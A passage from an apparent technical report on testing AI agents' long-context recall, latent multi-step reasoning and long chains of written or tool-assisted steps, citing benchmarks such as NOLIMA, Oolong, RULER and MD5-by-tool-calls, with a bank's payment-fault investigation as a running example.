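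Small models still show the difference clearly. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-4B's score on an ordinary needle test rose from 93.8% at 4,000 tokens to 99.2% at 32,000, while its score on the NOLIMA questions fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. The 30.6% score at 4,000 tokens means the model often couldn't make the connection even in a short text.

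A model may also take a shortcut by guessing a likely character without finding the sentence. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) guards against this by making the model cite the sentence supporting its answer. It also adds a version in which a second hidden sentence contradicts common knowledge, so a model that relies on what it learned in training will answer incorrectly.

### Tracking values and counting records

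Variable tracking requires a model to connect statements from several places in a text. A tester scatters lines such as `a = 7`, `b = a` and `c = b` through a long text and asks which variables equal 7. Adding a second chain with a different starting value prevents a model from getting full marks by listing every variable it finds. Variable tracking is part of RULER, a widely used set of tests. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER as largely saturated for leading models, meaning that their scores are too close to the maximum to tell the models apart.

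Questions about a whole collection are harder because every record may affect the answer. If the bank wants to know in which month the most customers complained about double debits, the model has to classify each message, note its date and count. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) builds questions of this kind from thousands of short texts that are easy to classify individually, such as text messages that are either spam or not. When the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 90.9% to 62.4% and GPT-5's fell from 85.6% to 46.4%. Leading models had still not saturated this test in October 2026, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management*.

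The models struggled more with picking out the relevant records and adding them up than with classifying the texts. When Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct label beside every text, the scores of four models rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 percentage points.

Some of the failures, however, are weak evidence about memory. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro used up its output allowance on reasoning in 45% of cases and returned no answer. GPT-5.2 did worse overall than the older GPT-5 because it attempted only 32% of the questions, while GPT-5 attempted 83%. When it did attempt a question, GPT-5.2 was right more often (52.8% against 44.5%). Testers should therefore report separately how often a model answers and how often its answers are right.

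A model can pass a counting test by reading only a sample of the input. If 60% of the messages are complaints, a model that reads 101 of them at random will correctly say that most are complaints about 98% of the time. Asking for an exact count prevents this. Bertsch and colleagues give partial credit of 0.75^d for a count that is off by d, so an error of one earns 75% and an error of ten earns less than 6%. An agent can also label the records one by one and have a short program add them up. That may be the best way to do the bank's work, but the model only has to consider one record at a time.

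*Staying on Task* (2026) uses a stricter standard and counts a document as complete only if every required item in the output is right. At 128,000 tokens of input and output combined, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, the best of seven open models completed 41 of 240 documents, and four completed none.

### Comparing passages throughout the text

Counting needs only a running total, whereas finding two lines that conflict requires comparing lines with each other. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, tested comparison in a very simple form. They gave models a list of about 26,000 random strings of letters, roughly 128,000 tokens, and asked for the one place where five strings in a row are in alphabetical order. In a harder version they added eight near misses, runs of five with one pair swapped. These are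 the scores, in percent, with reasoning set to high:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the ordered run of five | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Find the longest ordered run | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Find the run of five, with near misses scattered through the list | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Find the run of five, with the near misses grouped beside it | 98 | 70 | 64 |

Opus almost always picks the correct run when it is side by side with eight near misses, so it can tell them apart. It fails when the same near misses are scattered through the list. Jain and Velingker suspect that a group of nearly ordered runs stands out from the random strings around it, which would give the model a shortcut to the right part of the list. When the models were wrong, even the first word of their answer was wrong, so they were failing to find the run rather than failing to copy it.

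Jain and Velingker's results partly reflect their limit of 16,000 output tokens, since running out was the main cause of failure. With 128,000 output tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 92% on the basic task instead of 62%. But with the same allowance, it scored only 10% when the strings were shortened to fit 60,000 items into the same number of input tokens, so the number of items to check mattered as well as the length of the text. In lists made from real documents, scattered near misses lowered scores much less, with Opus falling from 61% to 49%.

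A short program could quickly solve every version of this task, so the scores measure what a model can do through attention and written reasoning alone. An agent that can run code would do far better. The bank's problem is harder to solve with a program because someone first has to define what it means for two lines of code to conflict.

Graph questions test relations that span the whole input. The input lists thousands of links, such as "A leads to B", and the model has to find everything within a given number of steps of a starting point. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* lists company-reported scores of 80.0% for Claude Mythos Preview, 61.5% for Opus 4.6 and 45.4% for GPT-5.5 on inputs above 128,000 tokens. GPT-5.5's score shows that a recent model with a window of over a million tokens can still miss many of the connections in an input that fills a fraction of that window.

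To test the vendor's claim this way, a tester could plant two conflicting lines in an invented program, vary the distance between them, and scatter through the rest of the program other pairs that almost conflict. If the agent finds the real conflict only when those other pairs are grouped together or absent, it isn't comparing lines across the whole program.

### Position, competition and bandwidth

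Many models use material near the beginning or end of an input better than material in the middle, an effect called *lost in the middle*. A tester can measure it by moving the same sentence to different depths in the input. Engineers can reduce it by changing how a model encodes positions, but this can lower scores on other tests. In the Qwen experiments described above, one such method, Ms-PoE, raised Qwen2.5-7B's average NOLIMA score from 28.5% to 32.9% but lowered its average on the needle test from 83.5% to 68.5%. Modarressi and colleagues found that when a question took two steps of association, the total length of the text mattered more than where the sentence was.

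Competition for attention is a likely reason why length matters. Each extra passage can take attention weight from the right one, and passages that resemble it should take the most. *UNREAL* (2026) tested this by adding passages to NOLIMA questions while keeping the right passage in the input. Passages that a search had selected as similar to the question did more harm than the same number of random ones, and the difference grew with the amount of text. Better search would not remove the whole problem. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that longer inputs reduced performance even when models retrieved everything they needed.

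A third possible cause is a limit on how much information can pass from one part of the input to another. Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, studied this with a simplified mathematical model, the *bounded attention prefix oracle* (BAPO). It cuts the input into an earlier and a later part, and only two things can cross the cut:

- a summary of the earlier part, at most *a* bits long, which the system has to write without knowing what comes later;
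- at most *b* individual tokens from the earlier part, which the system selects by examining each one separately in light of the later part.

The system has to work wherever the input is cut. Schnabel and colleagues call a problem *BAPO-easy* if some fixed *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of any length, and *BAPO-hard* if one of them has to grow with the input.

Looking up one payment is easy, because a single token can hold the answer (a = 0, b = 1). Checking whether an earlier number cancels the last one is also easy. If the last number is +7, the system looks for −7. But checking whether any *two* earlier numbers add up to −7 is hard. A −3 matters only if there is a −4 somewhere, and the system has to judge each number without looking at the others. If *b* is fixed, the summary has to grow in proportion to the length of the list. The proof uses remainders, as on a clock face, but the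 reason is the same. Finding a route through a network, which includes variable tracking with chains of any length, is also hard.

Deciding whether most records are of one kind is also hard, but only barely, because the summary has to carry a running count, which takes about log₂ n bits for n records, or 20 bits for a million. A language model's internal vectors can hold far more than that, so the theorem alone does not show that language models must fail at counting. That prediction also depends on the conjecture that the bandwidth a trained model uses reliably is small and constant.

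Schnabel and colleagues support the conjecture with experiments on GPT, Claude and Gemini models available in early 2025. Without written reasoning, most of the models did well on easy problems at every length tested, but none did better than guessing on the hard ones at a length of 200. The models were also much better at finding one negative hotel review among positive ones than at judging whether most reviews were positive. The cause of the low bandwidth is unknown, but it could be training, as it was for the N-back errors described above.

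The mathematical model is more powerful than a real language model in some ways, since it allows unlimited computation on both sides of the cut and perfect knowledge of positions. It is more limited in other ways, such as being able to attend only to the original tokens, while a real model can also attend to intermediate results. The proofs for counting, routes and sums of two earlier numbers still hold in a version with several layers of attention.

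With written reasoning, where the system writes intermediate steps and reads them back, a summary of 2 bits and 3 attended tokens are enough for any problem that a computer can solve, though the number of steps may be impractically large. In the experiments, the reasoning model o3 did extremely well on the hard problems, but it sometimes wrote more than 10,000 tokens for inputs of at most a few hundred items. Long inputs can exhaust the token budget for this reasoning, as they did for Gemini on Oolong.

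### Calculating an effective length

To summarise results at several lengths, Modarressi and colleagues use an *effective length*, the longest input at which a model keeps at least 85% of its score on short texts. Suppose the vendor's agent scores 96% on short programs. The threshold is then

0.85 × 96% = 81.6%

| Length in tokens | Score | At or above 81.6%? |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 90% | yes |
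| 128,000 | 84% | yes |
| 512,000 | 71% | no |

The effective length is 128,000 tokens, even if the context window holds a million. The score crosses the threshold somewhere between 128,000 and 512,000 tokens. If it fell steadily with each doubling of length, the crossing would be at about 165,000, and a test at 256,000 would help check that. By the same measure, GPT-4o had an effective length of 8,000 tokens on the NOLIMA questions, a sixteenth of its window.

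The number can flatter a weak model. One that scores 60% on short programs has a threshold of 51%, so if it scores 52% at 512,000 tokens, its effective length is four times the vendor's, although it gives fewer right answers at every length. *100-LongBench* (2025) proposes reporting the relative change instead:

(score at that length − base score) / base score

This gives −26% for the vendor's agent at 512,000 tokens and −13% for the weak model, so it has the same drawback. Either figure needs the base score beside it, and also the name of the test, since a model may have an effective length of a million tokens for finding a sentence and less than 128,000 for counting records. On Oolong, for example, Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.9% at 8,000 tokens and 62.4% at 128,000. If the first score serves as the base, the threshold is 77.3%, so the model's effective length on that test is less than 128,000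 tokens.

### People with the same documents

A person reading 240 words a minute needs almost seven hours to read 128,000 tokens and about 52 hours to read a million. People therefore can't take these tests in the usual hour-long session, and human baselines are rare. On LongBench v2, the multiple-choice test from which Jain and Velingker took their real documents, human experts with 15 minutes per question scored 53.7%, and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 57.7% in 2024. But a person reading at that speed gets through only 3,600 words in 15 minutes, and the documents range from about 8,000 words to 2 million. The comparison therefore shows that a machine could already beat people who were skimming, but doesn't show whether it could beat people who had read the material.

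Machines are almost certainly far better at finding exact details in a long text than anyone who has read it once. In the address test described above, people could keep track of about seven current addresses, and nobody could reproduce the third of eight similar poems after a week of reading. Leading models are probably also better at counting records. A reader without notes would lose count long before the end of a 128,000-token file, though she might still estimate the proportions well. She would do much better if she knew the question from the start, because she could count as she read, but in Oolong the question comes only at the end.

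The comparison between people and models changes when people can take notes. Some of Oolong's questions concern transcripts of a Dungeons & Dragons show whose episodes last four to five hours. The correct answers come from fans who recorded dice rolls and spells by hand and checked each other's records. GPT-5 scored about 59% on questions about a single episode. The fans' own accuracy is unknown, since their records define the right answers, and they had no time limit. Still, by taking careful notes, they produced a record that researchers trust more than any model's output.

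A person would find Jain and Velingker's lists tedious but not difficult. She could compare each string with the next, keep a tally of the current run, and finish 26,000 comparisons in a little over seven hours at one per second. Scattered near misses would hardly slow her down, because she checks every pair anyway. She would make some mistakes through boredom, but she should easily beat the 2% that the best of the 2026 models scored without code.

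A person with notes and a day to work can therefore still match these models on tasks that require complete, careful checking. To find out how many programmers could do the same with the bank's code, the tester can reuse the two conditions from the storage, updating and relating tests, one from memory and one with notes. In the notes condition, the programmers should also have a search tool and several days, and the agent should have its full harness.

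## Testing chains of inference made without written steps

People did much better on long documents once they could take notes. Models depend on notes too, because a standard language model can feed a result from its later layers back to its first layer only by writing it down. Testing a model without written steps shows how many dependent steps it can complete before it produces its next token. This bears on the vendor's claim because it separates what the model can work out internally from what it can work out with notes.

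### Why depth is limited

Suppose a payment can be pending, sent, retried or settled, and a log lists the events that move it from one state to another. The effect of each event depends on the state before it, so finding the final state means following a dependency chain. A person would go down the log and update the state line by line. A standard language model can't loop like this while producing one token, because its layers run in a fixed order. Layer 31 can use a result from layer 30, but layer 5 can't. A longer log gives the model more tokens to process in parallel, but doesn't add layers.

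Most language models use the transformer, a design of stacked attention layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that one pass through a transformer can compute no more than a shallow, very wide network of simple gates can, however long the input is.

The formal version uses threshold gates, which take any number of bits and report whether at least k of them are 1. TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no problems that circuits of these gates can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input length n grows and their size is at most a polynomial in n. The theorem is

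problems solvable by a fixed-depth transformer in one pass ⊆ uniform TC⁰

where "uniform" means that one simple procedure can generate the circuits for every n. The theorem assumes that every number inside the model has at most a constant times log n bits, and that the parts of each layer that handle one token at a time need little memory.

Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If so, no transformer of this kind can solve every system of linear equations in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that the limit concerns exact solutions for long enough inputs, so a model may still do well on short ones.

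The inputs don't have to be very short, because a model can process the payment log without taking one event at a time. It can work out the joint effect of each pair of neighbouring events for every possible starting state, then combine pairs into fours and fours into eights. Eight events take three rounds, and a thousand take ten. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that 32 layers are enough to track any system with a fixed number of states over 107 events, and 80 layers are enough for about 440,000. In this construction, each doubling of the length adds four layers. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not produce them.

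*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how many steps models actually learn to follow through training. The task amounts to tracking an object with 60 possible orientations through a series of rotations. Without written steps, small models trained for the task could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. General-purpose Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters did far worse, getting at most 3% right without written steps, even with only four rotations. A lack of layers can't explain this, since the small models needed only eight layers to follow about 110 rotations. However, the Qwen3 models also had to look up each rotation's effect in the prompt.

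### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a model gains when it may write t(n) steps for an input of length n:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) written steps. TIME and SPACE are the sets of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve within a given number of steps and a given amount of memory, respectively, up to a constant factor. The left-hand part means that some transformer can solve with t written steps any problem the machine can solve in t steps. This result assumes idealised attention, which splits its weight equally among the best-matching tokens, and small changes to how the model masks and normalises its inputs.

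| Steps the model may write | What it can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need memory of about log n |
| About n | Every problem of tracking a fixed number of states, among others |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches similar conclusions under a different assumption, that the model's numbers have a fixed precision. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, finds that essentially all known results without written steps stay inside TC⁰.

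The experiments by He and colleagues agree with the theory. Small models that wrote the running result after every rotation got every sequence right, up to 128 rotations, the longest tested. When they replaced those results with meaningless text, accuracy fell to the guessing rate of one in 60. On a 2024 American mathematics competition, the same replacement cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of its reasoning hardly changed accuracy, because the model only had to find the sentence that stated the answer. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting them.

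### One question through the layers

Most tests of general-purpose models use facts instead of rotations. One such question is "In what year was the spouse of the composer of *Kinderszenen* born?" The composer is Robert Schumann, his wife was Clara Schumann, and she was born in 1819. A model that has to reply with only the year must look up three facts in its weights, and each lookup after the first needs the previous result.

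Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced two-step questions, such as who the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" is, through six models. On their account, the *Kinderszenen* question would go like this:

1. In the early layers, the vector for the token *Kinderszenen* comes to encode Robert Schumann.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries this to the last token of the question.
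3. In later layers, the model looks up his wife, and the vector at the last token comes to encode Clara.
4. The model then has to look up her year of birth in whatever layers remain.

In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the result of the first lookup became readable at about layer 8 on average and the result of the second at about layer 17. Biran and colleagues read these results by copying a vector into another prompt, where the model generated a description of what the vector represented.

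The second lookup can come too late because facts are stored in specific layers. Suppose layers 8 to 16 hold the link from Robert Schumann to his wife, but the model identifies him only in layer 18. By then, the layers that could have supplied Clara's name have already run. The same model can answer "Who was Robert Schumann's wife?" because the question gives it his name from the first layer.

To test this explanation, Biran and colleagues took questions that a model had got wrong although it could recall both facts, copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, and let the model continue. This produced the right answer in up to 66% of cases, a generous figure because a question counted if any pair of layers worked. The timing evidence is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the first intermediate answer appeared at about layer 9 when the model was right and layer 12 when it was wrong, but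 in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier in the failures. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) also found many cases in which the final answer was readable before the first intermediate answer, and found more such cases as chains got longer. Late lookups therefore explain some failures, but models don't always process the facts in order.

### Designing a sound test

The *Kinderszenen* question would be a poor test item. Many texts mention the piece and Clara Schumann together, so a model could link them without identifying the composer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues dropped questions whose first item and answer might have appeared together in training (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*). Biran and colleagues instead deleted parts of each question. If a model still answers "Yoko Ono" when asked for "the spouse of the performer"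 without being given the song, the tester should discard the item.

The tester also has to ask for each fact separately and prevent written steps by turning reasoning off and accepting only a bare answer. Discarding replies with extra text can bias the result, because a model may write more on harder questions. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns of possible selection effects for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which don't let a tester write the start of the reply.

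The score then needs comparing with what the single facts predict. If a model knows each of two facts 90% of the time, independently, it should know both for

0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

of the questions. A score of 50% would mean that it answers only about 62% of the questions for which it has both facts (50/81). Independence is rarely exact, since a model that knows one fact about a composer probably knows others. But with two rates of 90%, the share of questions with both facts known has to lie between 80% and 90%, so a score of 50% shows a failure to combine them in any case. With three facts, the expected rate is 73% and the minimum is 70%.

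Teaching a model invented facts is the strictest way to rule out shortcuts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) did this with models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. Without written steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was natural. One possible reason is that natural facts appear in many training texts, so a model may store them in more than one layer.

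### Filler tokens and repeated questions

*Filler tokens*, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, give a model more tokens to process between the question and the answer, but no information. Each filler token passes through the same layers, so filler adds parallel computation without adding serial depth. The extra computation can help a model use its existing depth fully. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proved that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰.

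In 2023, filler gave commercial models no benefit. Some recent ones gain a lot, as Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found:

| Task | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to one recalled fact | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Add two recalled facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Give the last letter of a name that the model has to recall | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
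| Solve a short system of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |

Brauer and colleagues also examined the vectors for the filler tokens. For example, when DeepSeek V3 added the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number tended to be readable early in the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was not. The model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them. A score of 50% instead of 81% would reveal the same failure without looking inside the model.

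Repeating the question can also help, probably because each token can draw only on earlier ones. In the first copy, the model processes "spouse" before it reaches *Kinderszenen*, but every word in the second copy can draw on the complete question.

### Frontier models in 2025 and 2026

Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, showed that filler helps leading commercial models on longer chains. Brauer and colleagues report his result for Gemini 3 Pro, whose accuracy on three-step questions rose from 18% to 34% when it processed 300 counting tokens before answering.

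A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes at a given success rate. In Redwood Research's *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon*, Greenblatt also estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes at a 50% success rate on mathematics problems without written reasoning. He found that horizons were doubling every nine months and that repeating the problem in the prompt substantially improved performance. The human completion times are the weak point, because Opus 4.5 itself estimated them.

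Results from 2026 vary widely between models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* tested 13 models on two tasks, the second of which was multiplication. Without filler, GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% and 98.5%, while GPT-5.2 scored 23.2% and 33.2%. Filler raised GPT-5.2's score on the first task by 3 points and lowered its multiplication score by 2.3.

*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, a forum post from September 2026, finds that Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at chaining facts silently, though still bad at some of the questions. Another post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, reports that Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 tests, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5. It describes its results as consistent with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of a 30-minute time horizon on mathematics. The researchers had earlier expected horizons to reach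 30 minutes only by the end of the decade. The post's estimate is rough because the tests include few long tasks and Astra is close to the maximum score on many of the others.

OpenAI's Astra model may be able to do more sequential computation per token. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes press reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers several times before writing a token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, cautions that the original report may have misunderstood the method.

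Researchers have a measure that could settle how much deeper a new design is. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count the longest path of simple arithmetic operations that a model can carry out without passing through readable text. Their upper bound for Google's Gemma 3 27B is 11,662. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, refine the definition and give an approximate formula for standard transformers:

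depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d the length of each token's vector and S the number of tokens, with each logarithm rounded up. A model with 80 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and an input of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880 operations. This allows far fewer than 6,880 steps of reasoning, because looking up one fact takes many operations. Feeding the vectors back into the model instead of writing tokens multiplies the depth by the number of rounds.

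OpenAI hasn't published Astra's design. Sheffield and colleagues quote its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of its current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it. By the rule of four layers per doubling, going from 80 layers to 160 would multiply the length of payment log that a model could track by about a million, if training produced the right weights. Chains of facts would probably gain much less, because each lookup depends on the result of the one before.

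### People working in their heads

A person has no fixed number of layers. She can think of Robert Schumann, use his name to recall Clara, and continue for as long as she likes. She is limited by forgetting, which became more likely with each further calculation in Hitch's model of mental arithmetic. With the payment log in front of her, she has to remember only the current state, so she could probably follow hundreds of events. Multiplying two five-digit numbers in her head is much harder because she has to remember many partial results.

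Comparable human scores on these tests are hard to find, and the verdict would depend on what the tester held equal:

- **Clock time.** A model can produce a token in a fraction of a second, before a person has finished reading the question. It would win on almost anything it can answer at all. If both had five minutes, the person could keep thinking, but a standard model that may not write has no way to use the extra time.
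- **Steps.** If both face the same number of dependent steps, with the material in view and no time limit, the person has the advantage on tasks like the rotations. She could probably look up four rotations in turn, while the Qwen3 models almost always failed. With facts, the tester would have to choose ones that both sides know.
- **Notes.** Banning notes for both sounds fair, but it takes more away from the model. Silent thought lets a person reuse a result from the beginning, and a standard model can do that only by writing. If both may write, the model can follow far longer chains, and the comparison turns on how errors build up over many steps.

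A compromise would be to let the model write each step but delete everything except its last four results, which is close to the number of chunks people can hold in working memory.

Greenblatt's figure of 3.5 minutes compares a model under one of these conditions with people under another. The human times are for mathematics competition contestants, who may use scratch paper, while the model had none. Without paper, people would take much longer on some of the problems and might not solve others at all, so the figure understates how well the model would compare with people who also had no notes.

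For the payment fault, the bank should let both its programmers and the agent write notes, since both will have them on the job. If the vendor insists that the model can trace the double debit to its cause without writing down the steps, the tester should keep the number of steps equal, use invented code and accept only an answer with no working shown.

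## Testing long chains of written or executed steps

When a model can write down each result, its reliability, rather than its fixed number of layers, limits how long a chain it can follow. Suppose the vendor's agent goes through the bank's payment log one event at a time, writes down the payment's new state after each event, and gets 99% of these updates right. It will usually reach the right final state after 20 events, but after 1,000 its chance is about one in 23,000, because each state depends on the one before.

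### How errors compound

Let p be the chance of getting one step right. If p is the same for every step, the steps are independent and a single mistake ruins the result, the chance of completing n steps is p^n. The step horizon is the number of dependent steps a system completes at a stated success rate. For a success rate s, it is the n at which p^n = s, or

n = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 99% success |
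|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the horizon ten times longer. On a single-step test, going from 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy would look like almost no progress. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests therefore hide much of the improvement in models. The last column matters more to the bank, which can't use a procedure that fails half the time.

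Real errors can break all of these assumptions. An agent may notice a mistake and repair it. If it repairs nine mistakes in ten, an error rate of 1% effectively falls to 0.1%, and the horizon at 50% success rises from 69 steps to 693.

Mistakes may also cluster, which can lengthen the horizon. Suppose an agent misreads the instructions in half of its runs and gets 2% of steps wrong in those runs, but makes no mistakes in the other half. Its average accuracy is still 99%, but it completes 69 steps in 62% of runs instead of 50%, and 1,000 steps in about half of them.

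An error rate that rises along the way shortens the horizon. If an agent gets 0.01% of first steps wrong and the rate grows by 0.01 percentage points with every step, its horizon is about 117 steps, compared with 6,931 if the rate stayed constant. A tester who measured only the first step would overestimate the horizon almost sixtyfold.

### Testing execution alone

A model that fails at a long task may have chosen the wrong steps or carried out the right ones badly. Sinha and colleagues test only execution by giving the model the plan and the knowledge it needs. The knowledge is a dictionary in the prompt that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. The plan is the one or more words the model receives on each turn. The model looks up their values, adds them to a running total and reports the new total.

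All but the smallest models got nearly every first step right. But without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns of one word each. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. The models made almost no errors when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers, so the difficulty was in doing both while keeping the total up to date.

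Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured the model's accuracy on turn 100. Even with a fully correct record, smaller models did worse on that turn than at the start, which is an effect of length alone. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect with a correct record, but they too became less accurate as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*. A model trained to predict text is likely to follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

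Self-conditioning can't shorten the step horizon as defined here, because the count ends at the first mistake. It matters for jobs that can continue after a mistake. If the agent gets one customer's payment wrong, the bank can correct it, but the bank has a bigger problem if that mistake makes the agent more likely to get the next customer's payment wrong too.

Qwen3 models trained to reason in writing didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong, possibly because the software removed their reasoning about earlier turns and their new reasoning didn't refer back to old answers. Keeping only the most recent turns also helped models that answered directly. This suits tasks where the model needs only the latest total, but an agent looking for the double debit also needs to know what it ruled out last week. Asking models to check their earlier answers was less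 effective. It helped the Gemma models at first but filled their context windows sooner, while the Qwen models made new mistakes as they checked.

For reasoning models, Sinha and colleagues searched for the largest number of words a model could handle in a single turn while getting the sum right at least 80% of the time. The last column below gives the error rate that would produce each horizon if p^n held:

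| Model | Step horizon at 80% success | Implied error per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.010% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 0.052% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.058% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

Without written reasoning, none of the large models that Sinha and colleagues tested managed more than six additions. The formula would give GPT-5 a horizon of about 6,800 additions at 50% success. These models date from 2025, so the figures don't show the limits of the leading systems of late 2026. The task is also easier than a strict dependency chain, since a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups. When Sinha and colleagues replaced the numbers with small matrices, whose product depends on their order, models without written reasoning failed to multiply even two.

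### Computing a fingerprint in 196 tool calls

A stricter chain comes from MD5, an old method for turning a message into a 128-bit fingerprint. It scrambles four 32-bit numbers over 64 rounds, and nobody can guess the result without doing the steps. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, carry out the method with seven tools that do the arithmetic exactly. In each round the model calls one tool for the round's constants, another to combine three of the four numbers and another to produce a new number. With two calls at the start and two at the end, a full run takes

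2 + 64 × 3 + 2 = 196 calls

Between calls, the model has to copy the numbers correctly and move each one to its new place. Pai and Xian used inputs whose fingerprints the model was unlikely to have memorised.

Pai and Xian report that the model got the fingerprint right in 21 of 34 completed runs, or 62%. But they had logged 105 sessions with that provider's servers, and the other 71 produced no fingerprint. In some of these the model looped or stopped early, and others were development runs that the researchers aborted. Counting every session, the success rate is 20%. If each call were 99% accurate, about 14% of runs would be expected to succeed, while a 62% success rate implies 99.75% accuracy per call. The fair success rate lies between 20% and 62%, and the reported counts aren't enough to narrow that range.

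The harness made the largest difference. When the harness returned the model's own reasoning to it on every turn, the model could reach the end. Otherwise, runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls, even if the harness put exactly the same text into the model's visible messages. Pai and Xian don't give success counts for this comparison, but it fits GPT-5.6 Sol's gain on ARC-AGI-3 from a harness that kept its reasoning. On another provider's servers, the same weights produced only two fingerprints in 73 sessions, both wrong.

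This seems to conflict with the adding task, in which models did well without their earlier reasoning. The difference is probably that the last answer in the adding task contains everything the model needs for the next one, while in MD5 the model must also track which round it has reached and which number belongs where.

Some of the errors were not independent. In seven long runs, the model skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, and all seven runs failed. Pai and Xian also tried a version in which additional copies of the model did the arithmetic, with three copies voting on each result. They say this version could also compute a whole fingerprint, but they don't report how many times it succeeded. Most of its failures happened because the copy that carried the numbers between calls made a mistake, and correcting all the arithmetic didn't fix those runs.

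### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

A team at Apple had started a public argument about such failures in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 8 disks take 255 moves and 10 disks take 1,023.

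Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that size, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

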